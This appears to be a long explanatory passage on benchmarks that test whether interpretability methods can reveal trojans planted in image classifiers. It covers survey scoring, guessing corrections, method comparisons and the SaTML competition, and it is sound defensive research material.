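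The result is still informative, because the scores come from the model under study and a description can't do well just by sounding plausible. The researchers also chose among the ten independent agents' descriptions by predictiveness, which gave those agents a similar advantage, and SAIA still did better. GPT-4's comparison with the true rule is more independent, and it also favours SAIA, though by a smaller margin. Checking and revising seems to help, but probably by less than the predictiveness curves suggest.

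SAIA's instructions may also make the task easier. They list contextual and demographic biases among the possibilities, and their two examples of a good answer are a preference for white dogs and one for surfboards on beaches. Both "white" and "beach" are among the benchmark's 18 attributes. These hints matter little when comparing agents with the same instructions, but an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of fault would not have them.

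Errors in the component detectors are a more basic problem, because they change which explanation is correct. The written rule might be "apron on a woman", but FairFace needs a visible face. A woman photographed from behind would probably be missed, so the actual rule would be closer to "apron on a person with a visible, female-looking face". An explanation that mentioned visible faces would be more accurate than the official answer but might lose marks for differing from it. Benchmark makers could measure such errors by running each assembled model on photographs that people have labelled for both the object and the attribute.

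Image generators can also make an attribute harder for an agent to find. The generator used here almost always drew a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie", which makes it hard to notice that a tie detector relies on men. Li and colleagues varied this bias by replacing "a person" with "a man" in 0% to 100% of cases and with "a woman" in the rest. SAIA found the right attribute at all five settings but needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. In another experiment, they replaced half of the prompts with blank text. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either changed its approach or ignored the pictures.

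### Which methods can take the test

An assembled model works with any explanation method that needs only pictures and scores. These methods include agents, methods that describe the highest-scoring pictures, and saliency methods that cover one region at a time and record how the score changes. Covering the sand could change SigLIP's answer and lower the score, so a saliency map made this way could reveal the beach.

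Methods based on gradients are at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with their quality. The attribute detector's answer is a plain yes or no, so a tiny change to the pixels almost never alters it. As long as the answer stays the same, the score is O multiplied by a constant c, which is 1 on a beach and 1 − α elsewhere. It follows that:

gradient of the score = c × gradient of O

However strongly the model relied on beaches, its gradient map would therefore differ from the bird detector's only in overall brightness. Feature synthesis by gradients would fail too. It usually starts from noise, where the score is a random number that doesn't indicate how to improve the image. Starting from a picture of a bird would solve that problem, but the gradients would still not add a beach. Benchmark makers could fix this by replacing the yes-or-no answer with SigLIP's graded score, which changes smoothly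 with the pixels.

That change would not help methods that read a network's activations, such as concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders. Grounding DINO may represent birds and SigLIP may represent beaches, but only a line of code connects the two, so no layer contains a learned representation of the combination for these methods to find. The same applies to neuron descriptions that rely on a network's internal structure.

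Benchmark makers could train a single network to reproduce the assembled model's scores, which would give these methods activations to examine. But that network might learn a slightly different rule, such as "bird and pale ground", so they would again have to check what it had learned.

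## Scoring an explanation against the planted answer

Scoring an explanation of a classifier with a known fault means asking someone to name the fault from the explanation and marking their answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this with an online survey in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier version of the trojan benchmark's paper. They also tried to replace the survey participants with CLIP.

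### Ten pictures and eight options

The survey tested nine feature synthesis methods on the twelve disclosed trojans. For each method, the researchers did the following.

1. They took the method's ten best visualisations for each trojan.
2. They wrote eight answer options for each trojan, consisting of the trigger and seven alternatives that resembled it in colour, in meaning or in both.
3. They added an attention check, a question with an unmistakable visualisation, and discarded the answers of anyone who got it wrong.
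4. They sent the survey to 100 paid participants.

A tenth survey combined the pictures from all nine methods, which brought the total to 1,000 participants. Nobody took two surveys, because a person who had recognised a fork in one method's pictures would already know the answer when they saw the next method's. Different people therefore judged each method, so small differences between methods may partly reflect differences between the groups. The combined survey also showed up to 90 pictures per question instead of ten, so people could do better on it simply because they had more to look at.

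For the fork trojan, a participant would see something like this (the wrong options are invented):

> *A row of ten small pictures, several of them with greyish parallel bars on a blurred background.*
>
> Which of these do the pictures resemble most?
>
> comb · corkscrew · fork · key · rake · scissors · spatula · whisk

Participants only have to say what the pictures look like, so they don't need to know what a trojan is. The difficulty depends heavily on the wrong options. A few grey bars would be enough to pick "fork" over "cloud", "carpet" and "banana", but if the list includes "comb" and "rake", the participant also needs to see a handle or a plate.

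The options were words for natural features but pictures for patches and styles, so a participant could match colours or textures without being able to name anything.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

The best single method had an identification rate of 49%, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the rules of the later competition. Some of those correct answers were lucky. If a share k of participants recognise the trigger and everyone else picks one of the eight options at random, the expected rate is

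observed rate = k + (1 − k) × 0.125

and therefore

k = (observed rate − 0.125) / 0.875

For 49%, k is 0.365 / 0.875, or about 42%.

This correction is probably too small, because few people guess completely at random. Suppose everyone who fails to recognise the fork can rule out four options as the wrong colour. Their chance of guessing correctly is then 25%, and k falls to (0.49 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 32%. Ruling out options requires some information from the pictures, but much less than naming the fork unaided.

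The rate for a single trojan is also subject to chance. Its standard error, the typical size of the error from surveying only n people, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the true rate. With 100 participants, this is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 5 percentage points. If 20 people failed the attention check, it would be 5.6 points.

Random guessing scores 12.5% on average, with a standard error of 3.3 points, so it scores 20% or higher on a given trojan about 2% of the time. Nine methods tested on twelve trojans give 108 results, so even if every method were useless, we would expect two or three results of at least 20%, which might look like modest successes.

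### Twelve trojans are a small sample

The average over twelve trojans comes from about 1,200 answers. If these were independent answers to a single question, the standard error of a 49% average would be only 1.4 points. That figure measures the uncertainty about how a larger crowd would do on the same twelve trojans. People usually want to know how the method would do on other trojans, and for that the sample size is closer to twelve.

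The following rates are invented to show the size of the effect. They average 49%.

| Kind | Identification rates for four trojans |
|---|---|
| Patch | 95%, 85%, 60%, 50% |
| Style | 10%, 15%, 20%, 15% |
| Natural feature | 90%, 70%, 45%, 33% |

The standard deviation of these twelve rates is 31 points. Dividing by √12 gives a standard error of 9 points for the average, more than six times the earlier figure. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 69%. Ten times as many participants would hardly narrow the interval, because the trojans would still differ from one another.

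The makers deliberately chose four trojans of each kind, so the kinds are not a random draw. If a new benchmark kept the same mix, only the variation within each kind would matter, and the standard error in this example would be 5.6 points. That is still about four times the standard error calculated from the number of answers alone. The makers also picked the triggers by hand, so the triggers may be less representative than even this calculation assumes.

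Comparing two methods on the same trojans is easier. If method A beats method B by about 5 points on every trojan, subtracting B's rate from A's for each trojan removes the wide spread between trojans. The relevant standard deviation is that of the twelve differences.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, faced the same trade-off when they asked people to interpret sparse autoencoder units from six vision networks. In a pilot of 80 units with ten trials per unit, testing more units stabilised a network's overall score more than repeating the test on the same units. In the main study, they therefore tested 500 to 1,300 different units per network.

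### When a useless picture wins

Multiple choice has another weakness, which no correction based on the number of options can fix. Participants who see nothing recognisable still have to choose, and they may all lean towards the same option. Casper and colleagues suspect that this happened with TABOR on some of the style trojans. TABOR reconstructs triggers, and its developers had used it successfully on triggers of a few pixels. In this benchmark, its pictures looked essentially like random noise, but the noise may have resembled the correct style more than it resembled the alternatives.

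This could easily happen with jellybeans, because colourful speckles look more like jellybeans than like marble, straw or brick. If 40% of participants chose jellybeans for that reason alone, the formula above would give the method a genuine recognition rate of 31%.

Colin and colleagues measured a similar effect directly. In an established test, participants see pictures that activate a unit strongly and pictures that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. They replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, instead of the expected 50%, probably because people could still use the weakly activating pictures to rule out an answer.

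Measuring each network from its own baseline reverses their order. In earlier work, the first network scored 83% and the second 80%, but the first score is about 23 points above its baseline and the second about 26.

The remedy for a trojan survey is to measure the guessing rate for each question. A control group would answer the same questions with pictures that cannot reveal the trigger, such as noise with the same colours or the method's output for a clean model. The corrected score is then

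corrected score = (rate with the method − rate in the control group) / (1 − rate in the control group)

If 40% of the control group also chose jellybeans, the method's score would be zero.

### Letting people guess freely

Asking for a word or short phrase makes the test closer to debugging a real classifier, where there is no list of eight possible faults. The chance of guessing "fork" is close to zero, and nobody can get the answer from a picture of noise by ruling out weak alternatives.

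*VITAL* (2025), a paper on a synthesis method of the same name, uses both formats. Its 58 participants rated how well a picture matched a given word, rated how well pictures matched a set of reference photographs, and described a picture in their own words. The first task has the largest built-in bias, since the word tells participants what to look for. The researchers present the third as the realistic one and score each description by its similarity to the right answer. A separate test used fixed options.

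Free-text answers need a marking rule, and similarity scores provide only a rough one. Colin and colleagues also collected free descriptions and used CLIP to compare them with pictures that activate the unit. Individual scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, where chance was 0.19, and the medians for the six networks all fell between 0.253 and 0.274. Scores in such a narrow range can separate averages over hundreds of answers, but they would be a poor way to decide whether one person's "cutlery" should count as "fork".

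Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. People were most confident about DINOv2's units, but that network also had the lowest agreement between different people's descriptions.

Alternatively, a person can judge each near miss, as Casper and colleagues did when they accepted "wooden spoon" for a secret spoon trojan in the 2024 competition. That decision is uncontroversial, because a wooden spoon is a spoon. "Spoon" for "fork" is harder to judge. A lenient marker might give credit because the two objects are similar and lie on the same tables, but an engineer who looked for spoons would find a different fault, because in this network a spoon is the trigger for "lawn mower".

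The makers could therefore settle disputes by testing the guess on the classifier. They would collect pictures of the guessed thing, leave out any that contain the trigger, and check whether the classifier outputs the target class more often than usual. Pictures of spoons would presumably not make "cicada" more frequent, so "spoon" would fail. If "rake" passed, the network would have learned something broader than forks, and it would be unfair to mark the answer wrong. A broad guess such as "cutlery" needs a separate rule, because it includes the trigger but leaves the engineer with more to check.

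### CLIP as the reader

Surveys cost money and take time, so Casper and colleagues also gave the questions to CLIP. For each visualisation, the procedure was as follows.

1. CLIP turns the visualisation and the eight options, whether words or pictures, into lists of numbers.
2. A program computes the cosine similarity s between the visualisation and each option.
3. The program multiplies the similarities by a constant c and converts them into confidences that add up to 1:

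confidence(option i) = exp(c × s(i)) / (sum of exp(c × s(j)) over all eight options j)

When c is 100, small differences in similarity become large differences in confidence. For example, if the similarity is 0.25 for "fork", 0.24 for "comb" and 0.22 for each of the other six, the confidences are 60% for "fork", 22% for "comb" and 3% for each of the rest.

For seven of the nine methods, CLIP's score was its confidence in the correct option, averaged over the ten visualisations. The other two methods visualise ten different neurons, and perhaps only one of them is related to the trigger, so for these methods the researchers used only the visualisation that CLIP classified most confidently.

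People did better than CLIP, and more consistently, so Casper and colleagues recommend human trials until automated readers improve. Since the right answers are known, the higher human score shows that the pictures contained information CLIP missed. An automated reader could still be useful if it scored every method too low but ranked them correctly, so comparing its ranking with the human one matters more than comparing average scores.

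Some of CLIP's disadvantage may come from the averaging. Suppose three of ten pictures clearly show a fork, and CLIP gives "fork" a confidence of 90% on each, while the other seven are noise and get 12.5% each. CLIP's average for "fork" is then 36%. A person sees all ten pictures at once, notices the three forks and will probably choose "fork". Multiplying each option's ten confidences and rescaling the results would combine the evidence from the pictures and give "fork" almost 100%. However, this method can also turn a slight bias shared by ten noisy pictures into near certainty.

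The researchers also tried to automate free answers. They used SNAFUE, a method that finds photographs that fool a network when pasted into other pictures. A captioning program described each of ten photographs, and ChatGPT then summarised the captions. This worked when the photographs all showed cats or all showed children. For a set of black and white objects, the summary named the objects but missed the colours, and for a set with stripes and bars, ChatGPT found no common theme. Captions tend to name objects, so a summary of them will often miss a texture or a colour even if the language model summarises them perfectly.

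### Newer models in place of people

Models that read images directly have improved greatly since 2023. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could work out what a neuron responds to from the pictures that activate it most. Over five trials with 100 neurons each, its predictions were right 79.2% of the time. Its precision of 0.865 and recall of 0.698 imply that about half of the cases were positive, so guessing would have been right roughly 50% of the time.

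GPT-5.4 can therefore generalise from a set of photographs fairly well. But a model that stands in for people also has to fail where they fail. CLIP missed things that participants saw, whereas a stronger model might recognise a fork in a patch that looks like grey noise to people, and so give a high score to a method that doesn't help them.

In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) compared models with people more directly. They adapted five earlier studies of explanations and gave them to 14 multimodal models. For each study, they calculated a rank correlation between the models' results and the human findings, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

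| Task | What the study compares | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating interest in a recommended film | 6 kinds of explanation | 0.76 |
| Learning a rule from examples | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Deciding when to rely on a classifier | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving a classifier | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Willingness to follow advice after a refused loan | 200 plans, by how much they ask | 0.51 |

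The overall average correlation is 0.65, but high correlations often occur by chance in the studies with three conditions. Three of the six possible orders have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the right one, so a random order reaches 0.5 half the time. Exact matches are better evidence. In the learning task, eight of the 14 models reproduced the human order exactly, while random orders would match in about two cases. However, the models share much of their training data, so their results are not fully independent.

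Kenny and colleagues also explain when a model can be wrong about every score but right about the order. Let the model's error be its average score minus the human average. The order of two explanations is safe if

|error for A − error for B| < |human average for A − human average for B|

This condition could easily fail for visualisations. Suppose people identify triggers 45% of the time from synthesised patches and 40% of the time from photographs. If the model is better at interpreting photographs than patches, it might underestimate the rate for patches by 15 points and the rate for photographs by 5. Its estimates would then be 30% for patches and 35% for photographs, which would rank the two methods in the wrong order.

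*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows the same limit in the monosemanticity score, the simpler measure of how alike a neuron's pictures are. The paper compares the score with people's choices between two sets of pictures. People agreed with the score 55.7% of the time when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 93.5% of the time when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. An automatic reader is therefore most reliable when the difference between two methods is already obvious.

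Kenny and colleagues present models as a complement to user tests, and none of their five tasks involves recognising a trigger in synthesised pictures. A benchmark maker who wants to use a model should therefore check it on a sample of the actual questions. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a paper on language models, uses a procedure called the alternative annotator test. Three people and a model judge the same 100 examples. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the other two about as well as that person does, with a small allowance in the model's favour. The model in that study passed against all three people. The same check would work for trojan questions, but it should include pictures that people find unreadable.

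Human surveys are also becoming cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a $720 crowd study of five methods for explaining vision neurons. The researchers estimated that a conventional design would have cost $108,000. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to replace people than it was when Casper and colleagues tried CLIP.

### A scoring rule for a small benchmark

Suppose a team wants to find out whether a new synthesis method beats an existing one and can collect about 960 answers per method. The team must first decide how to divide those answers between concepts and readers. The table uses an illustrative standard deviation of 30 points for the variation in true identification rates between concepts.

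| Planted concepts | Readers per concept | Standard error of a method's average |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 80 | 8.8 points |
| 24 | 40 | 6.3 points |
| 48 | 20 | 4.5 points |

More concepts are better, but the team has to plant and check each one, and few readers will answer 48 questions carefully. A reasonable compromise is 24 concepts, 12 in each of two networks, with 40 readers per concept.

Each question comes in four versions. The first shows pictures from the new method, and the second shows pictures from the existing one. The third shows the existing method's pictures for the same target class in a clean model, which measures the guessing rate. The fourth shows ten photographs of the trigger itself. If readers fail even with those, the options are confusing and the team should rewrite them.

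Four groups of 40 readers each answer all 24 questions, with six questions in each version. The versions rotate between the groups, so 40 readers see each version of every question and nobody sees the same trigger twice. In the study by Colin and colleagues, about 14% of participants failed the quality checks, so the team should recruit around 190 people to end up with 160. Participants in that study received $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes. Paying 190 people the same amount would cost about $560 before fees.

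Readers first type a free guess and then choose from eight options, because seeing the options first would give the answer away. One of the wrong options should describe the target class itself, such as "insect wing" for the cicada, so that readers who see only wings can choose what they saw instead of guessing. The team writes down which free answers it will accept before collecting any, and the people who mark the answers do not know which version produced each one.

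The main score uses the multiple-choice answers, averaged over all concepts:

score = (rate with the method − rate with the clean model) / (rate with trigger photographs − rate with the clean model)

Suppose the averages are 16% for the clean model, 94% for the photographs, 42% for the existing method and 50% for the new one. On a scale where the clean model is 0% and the photographs are 100%, the existing method scores 26/78, or 33%, and the new one 34/78, or 44%. The free guesses appear next to these scores as an estimate of how often people would find the fault without a list.

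The new method leads by 8 points in the raw rates. If the difference between the methods varies across concepts with a standard deviation of 20 points, a lead must exceed about 8.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team should therefore report that it could not tell which method is better. Unlimited readers would lower the 8.4-point threshold only to about 7.6 points, while planting another 24 concepts would lower it to 5.8.

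## How existing methods did on the trojan test

Casper and colleagues published the first results of the trojan benchmark in 2023. They ran 16 saliency methods on pictures that already contained a trigger, and tested whether nine synthesis methods could produce a recognisable trigger without such pictures. Most saliency methods did no better than an edge detector. Even people who saw the pictures from all nine synthesis methods together picked the wrong trigger about half the time.

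### Saliency maps with the trigger in view

The saliency experiment used only patch trojans, because a pasted patch has an exact location. The researchers planted the same patches in two networks, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 (an older convolutional network with nineteen layers). They ran each saliency method on 100 pictures, each with a patch pasted in and none from that patch's target class. Each method produced a map that gave every pixel a value between −1 and 1. The score was the pixel-by-pixel correlation between this map and the correct mask, which had 1 at every pixel of the patch and 0 elsewhere.

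For comparison, the researchers also scored an edge detector, as Adebayo and colleagues had done in their scrambling test. An edge detector has no access to the network, so its score shows how well a map can score using only the photograph.

The paper counts ten methods based on gradients and six that change parts of the picture and record what happens to the output, but it names only nine of the gradient methods. Most of the methods consistently did worse than the edge detector. GradientSHAP, which averages gradients over altered versions of the picture, did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Only occlusion consistently beat it.

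Occlusion, one of the oldest and simplest of these methods, covers one small region of the picture at a time and records how far the class score falls. When the covered region contains the smiley, the "bullfrog" score should drop sharply, so the map highlights that region. Of the seven methods Lin and colleagues tested in 2021, the only one that uncovered the whole trigger was likewise "model-free", meaning that it did not depend on the network's internal workings. Being model-free can't be enough for a method to do well, though, because LIME and KernelSHAP also work only from inputs and outputs, and neither consistently beat the edge detector.

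A compact square is also easy to detect with occlusion. Casper and colleagues warn that the method struggles with very small features, very large ones and sets of features. If a picture contained two smileys, for example, the classifier would still output "bullfrog" when either one was covered, so the map might show nothing.

The test favored saliency maps because every picture contained the trigger. An engineer looking for an unknown fault usually has no such pictures. An engineer who had a hundred photographs with a smiley on them, all classified as "bullfrog", could find the fault just by looking at the photographs.

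The scoring, on the other hand, was strict. The patch covers p = 8.2% of the picture. If a map marks a share f of the patch's pixels and nothing else, its correlation with the mask is

correlation = √( f × (1 − p) / (1 − f × p) )

The table applies this formula, and the equivalent one for a map that marks too much, to four idealised maps.

| What the map marks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Exactly the patch | 1 |
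| A block twice as large that contains the patch | 0.67 |
| One quarter of the patch, such as the smiley's mouth | 0.48 |
| A random tenth of the patch's pixels | 0.30 |

All four maps would lead a viewer to the smiley. The map of the mouth might be the most accurate, if the network reacts only to the mouth. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, like the last one, while occlusion produces solid blocks, so some of occlusion's advantage may come from the shape of its maps. The green star is supposed to work only on wallets, so the wallet is also part of the answer, but the mask omits it. A map that marked both the star and the wallet would lose points for the wallet.

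The low correlations therefore show that the maps traced the patch badly, but not how many people would have missed the smiley when shown a map. This matters for the paper's claim that synthesis tools "do more with less", which the published version strengthens to "much more practical for debugging". The synthesis results are identification rates from human participants, while the saliency results are correlations with a mask, so the two can't be compared directly. The practical case for synthesis is that it needs no picture of the trigger.

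### Searching for a patch pixel by pixel

All nine synthesis methods start from the target class. The user knows, for example, that something makes the network output "bullfrog" and wants to find out what. For trojans that work only on images of one class, most of the methods also received pictures of that class, such as wallets for the green star trojan. Feature visualisation did not, because it does not paste anything into an existing picture.

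Two of the methods search for a patch by adjusting its pixels directly. Both minimise a quantity of the form

loss = −log(q) + λ × penalty

where q is the probability that the network gives to the target class once the patch is in the picture, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. They differ mainly in the penalty.

TABOR searches for a pattern and a mask together. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pattern shows:

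new picture = (1 − m) × original picture + m × pattern

The penalty grows with the size of the reconstructed trigger and the strength of its pixels. This makes sense for a trigger of a few pixels, and Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's earlier success on such triggers before adjusting its settings for their own. But when the trigger is a smiley of 4,096 pixels, a penalty on size may well favour a different pattern, because small, meaningless patterns can also push networks towards almost any class. TABOR's developers had already had difficulty with larger and more complex triggers.

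An adversarial patch starts as random pixels. The program pastes it into different pictures at random positions, applies random transformations, and adjusts the pixels to raise q. A patch that still raises q under these changes can't depend on one background or position. The penalty here is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is zero for a plain grey square and very high for noise, so the search favours smooth areas of colour.

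### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation generates a whole image that activates one neuron as strongly as possible. Casper and colleagues tried it on the output neuron for the target class and on neurons in the layer just before it.

They also represented the picture in two ways. The first, a Fourier representation, describes it as a sum of waves of different widths and directions, and the program adjusts the strength of each wave. The second uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. The program adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. Neighbouring pixels have similar coordinates and so tend to get similar colours, which favours smooth, connected shapes.

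With two kinds of neuron and two representations, feature visualisation accounts for four of the nine methods.

To choose the inner neurons, the researchers ran validation pictures through the network, doubled the activation of one neuron at a time, and kept the ten neurons for which this raised the target class's score most on average. Since the score is w(k) · h + b(k), doubling the entry h(j) raises it by exactly w(j) × h(j), where w(j) is the weight that class k gives to that entry. The procedure therefore selects the neurons with the highest value of

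w(j) × (average of h(j) over the validation pictures)

That average is a problem if the goal is to find a rare trigger. Suppose one neuron responds only to forks, with an activation of 3. If 33 of the 50,000 validation pictures contain a fork, its average activation is about 0.002, and with a weight of 1 for "cicada", its value in the ranking is also about 0.002. A neuron with an average activation of 0.4 and a weight of only 0.5 gets 0.2, a hundred times as much, and could represent something ordinary, such as leaves. A neuron that responds only to smileys, which ordinary photographs don't contain, would get practically zero. The procedure is a sensible way to find what usually contributes to a class score, but it is likely to miss the neurons that a trojan uses.

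### Starting from a picture generator

The remaining three methods rely on an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Casper and two co-authors introduced robust feature-level adversaries (RFLA) in 2021. The original version, named RFLA-Perturb in the benchmark, keeps the generator's weights fixed and changes its internal activations until the resulting patch pushes the classifier towards the target class. As with adversarial patches, the patch has to work under random transformations. Because the generator has learned to produce natural pictures, small changes to its activations usually produce recognisable surfaces and outlines.

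RFLA-Perturb produces one patch per search. RFLA-Gen, which was new in the 2023 paper, retrains the generator so that any list of random numbers yields a patch for the chosen class. One can then quickly produce many patches and keep the best. Its patches also look different from RFLA-Perturb's.

SNAFUE ("search for natural adversarial features using embeddings"), also new, shows only existing photographs. Casper and colleagues give three reasons for this. Synthetic patches are often hard to describe. Even a patch that looks like something may affect the network through a pattern that people don't notice. And failures in practice often involve unusual natural objects or combinations of them.

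The method works as follows, with numbers from the researchers' further experiments on a smaller network.

1. Create ten synthetic patches for the target class by perturbing a generator.
2. Run the patches and about 265,000 natural pictures through the classifier, and record the activations just before the last layer.
3. Give less weight to activations on which the ten patches disagree.
4. Take the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of a patch, leaving out any picture for which the classifier already has the target class among its ten most likely answers.
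5. Paste each of the 300 into other photographs and keep the ten that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class most.

The weight in the third step is

weight(j) = 1 − (standard deviation of activation j over the patches) / (mean of activation j over the patches)

or zero if this is negative. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. One with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.6 gets zero, because whatever it represents appears in some of the patches and not in others. The researchers also multiply all of a patch's activations by a number that reflects how well the patch fooled the network. As described, this second weighting does almost nothing, because cosine similarity does not change when one of the two lists is multiplied by a positive constant. Its only effect is to drop the least successful patch, whose number is zero.

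The filter in the fourth step is meant to remove photographs of cicadas, but it may also remove photographs of the trigger. If a photograph of a fork sets off the trojan, the classifier has "cicada" among its top answers, and the filter discards the photograph. A check by Casper and colleagues is consistent with this. When they added the four patch triggers to the natural pictures, SNAFUE's final ten included the right one for only two of the four trojans. However, the similarity search could equally have missed the other two. Running the filter on a clean model instead would remove the cicadas and keep the forks, and would show how much of the problem comes from the filter.

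### How often people found the trigger

Casper and colleagues ranked the methods by how many participants chose the right trigger from eight options. The table lists each method's average over the twelve trojans.

| Method | What shapes the picture | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Penalty on size and strength | Among the worst |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | Sum of waves | Among the worst |
| Output neuron, Fourier | Sum of waves | Among the worst |
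| Inner neurons, CPPN | Smooth function of position | Worse than the output neuron |
| Output neuron, CPPN | Smooth function of position | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | Penalty on total variation | In between |
| RFLA-Perturb | Image generator | Among the best |
| RFLA-Gen | Retrained image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Existing photographs | Among the best |

The highest average, which the competition report gives as 49%, came from a tenth group of participants, who saw the pictures from all nine methods at once. This average hides a sharp division by type of trojan, because no method was generally successful on the four styles. If the tenth group was at the guessing rate of 12.5% on those four, its average implies that it found the other eight triggers about 67% of the time:

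(12 × 49% − 4 × 12.5%) / 8 ≈ 67%

Under the same assumption, a method that revealed patches and natural features perfectly, but no styles, would average only 71%. "Less than half" therefore probably understates how much the pictures helped people with visible objects.

Casper helped create three of the four methods in the top group, RFLA-Perturb, RFLA-Gen and SNAFUE. The participants had no reason to favour them, and the survey was the same for every method, but people usually get better results from a method they developed than from someone else's code. The feature visualisations came from a public software library, and some runs for inner neurons failed and returned plain grey images. If all ten runs for a trojan failed, participants saw only grey. Such failures are weak evidence against the idea behind the method.

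### The case for combining methods

The tenth group did better than any of the others, but a lead of less than about 4 points over the best single method could be chance, even for these particular trojans. Each average has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 2 points.

Casper and colleagues conclude that the goal should be a toolbox rather than a single "silver bullet". Their stronger evidence for this is that different methods succeeded on different trojans, in ways that were hard to predict. Even the RFLA methods and SNAFUE, which work on similar principles, produced visibly different images. Suppose one method helps 90% of people identify the smiley trojan and 20% identify the fork, and another does the reverse. Each averages 55%, but people who always relied on the better method for each trojan would average 90%.

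The tenth group apparently fell far short of that ideal, perhaps partly because participants couldn't tell which pictures to trust. If nine good pictures of a fork appear among 80 of wings, noise and grey squares, "fork" is only one of several plausible answers. Showing everything at once is also a crude way to combine methods. An engineer would more likely use one method to form a guess and another to test it, which the survey didn't allow.

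### Built-in assumptions and hidden neurons

Many of the differences between the methods' results seem to come from built-in assumptions about what a picture looks like. TABOR makes few such assumptions and mostly produced noise. The methods that relied on generators or photographs, which build in much stronger assumptions, did well. But the methods also differ in many other ways, so the ranking alone is weak evidence for this explanation.

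The two visualisations of the output neuron give a cleaner comparison because both were made from the same neuron in the same network. They differed mainly in how the picture was built, one from waves and the other from a smooth function of position. The wave version was among the worst methods and the smooth version among the best. The network contained the same information both times, so the wave version did poorly because it failed to display that information. Different software settings could account for part of the gap.

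A method can also miss a trigger because of its assumptions about what images contain. A generator trained on ImageNet has learned to draw what is common in ImageNet photographs, so it may draw a smiley emoji poorly. SNAFUE is even more limited because it can only show what is in its collection of photographs.

Even a method with suitable assumptions may show the target class instead of the trojan, because the easiest way to raise the "bullfrog" score may be to draw a bullfrog. Tagade and Rumbelow entered the 2024 competition with their own method. According to the competition report, they found that maximising the class score tended to obscure subtler features, such as trojans, behind the stronger ones that the network had learned from ordinary pictures.

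Casper and colleagues suggest that it is difficult to learn about a network's overall behaviour from a few of its parts, such as individual inner neurons. A trigger's effect may be spread across many neurons. In a hypothetical example, a fork raises the cicada score by 5 points through 100 neurons that contribute 0.05 points each. Visualisations of ten of those neurons would cover a tenth of the effect, and none of them would have to look like a fork. A visualisation of the output neuron includes all 100 contributions.

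That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that the cause was the selection procedure, which favours neurons that are often active, or the failed runs. A better test would choose the neurons whose activity increases most when the trigger is added to a picture. An engineer couldn't do this without knowing the trigger, but the benchmark's makers could. If the ten neurons chosen this way still revealed nothing, the trigger would be spread too thinly for the method.

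### Why nobody found the styles

A weak association can't explain why every method missed the styles, whose success rates were 82% to 100%.

The size of the patches may explain some of the failures. A style covers the whole picture, while adversarial patches, the RFLA methods and SNAFUE all use a small square. A ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over a seven-by-seven grid, and a patch of 64 by 64 pixels covers about four of the 49 positions. The patch would need activations about twelve times as strong to affect the average as much as a fully restyled picture does. The search would then tend to produce an exaggerated pattern that doesn't look like real elephant skin.

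Size can't be the whole explanation, because two of the approaches could fill the image and still had no convincing success. Feature visualisation always fills the image, and Casper and colleagues adapted TABOR for the styles by letting it change every pixel and relaxing its penalties.

The 2024 competition tested four more methods on the same trojans in the same network. By then, several methods had helped people find every patch and natural-feature trigger, but according to the competition's report, the style triggers remained elusive. The report suggests that current techniques may be unable to display a style, that these styles may be too hard for members of the public to recognise, or both.

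One problem with the second explanation is that participants only had to match a style to one of eight pictures, and people can normally tell jellybeans from wood grain. However, the network learned the output of a style-transfer program, which may look quite different from the picture that supplied the style. If so, a method could reproduce the learned trigger accurately and participants would still fail to match it to the right picture. Researchers could settle this by showing participants restyled photographs from the poisoned training set with the same eight options. If participants matched those easily, the methods would be at fault.

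## How competitions score submitted methods

The SaTML competition opened the trojan benchmark to outside teams, whose methods had to help people name the triggers in the same poisoned network. Other contests score explanations by whether a team can recover a hidden rule, outline a patch, convince a panel of experts or write text close to a reference. A team could score well in any of them without explaining the classifier faithfully.

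### The two SaTML challenges

The competition ran from 22 September 2023 to 22 March 2024 and offered $8,000 in prizes. Under the rules published by MIT CSAIL, the main challenge was to beat the record of 49% on the twelve disclosed trojans. Entrants submitted ten machine-generated pictures for each trojan, or another medium such as text, along with code to reproduce the results and a brief description of the method. The organisers checked the code and then showed the pictures to 100 new participants in the benchmark's multiple-choice survey. The best entry won $4,000 and authorship of the competition report.

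Before the survey, the organisers rejected any entries that were incomplete, that they could not reproduce with the submitted code, or that consisted entirely of someone else's existing code.

The main weakness, which these checks couldn't remove, was that entrants already knew all twelve triggers. An entrant could run a method from fifty random starting points, keep the run whose patches looked most like forks, and submit code that reproduces that run. The code would pass because it did generate the pictures, and the rules did not specify how to choose among a method's outputs.

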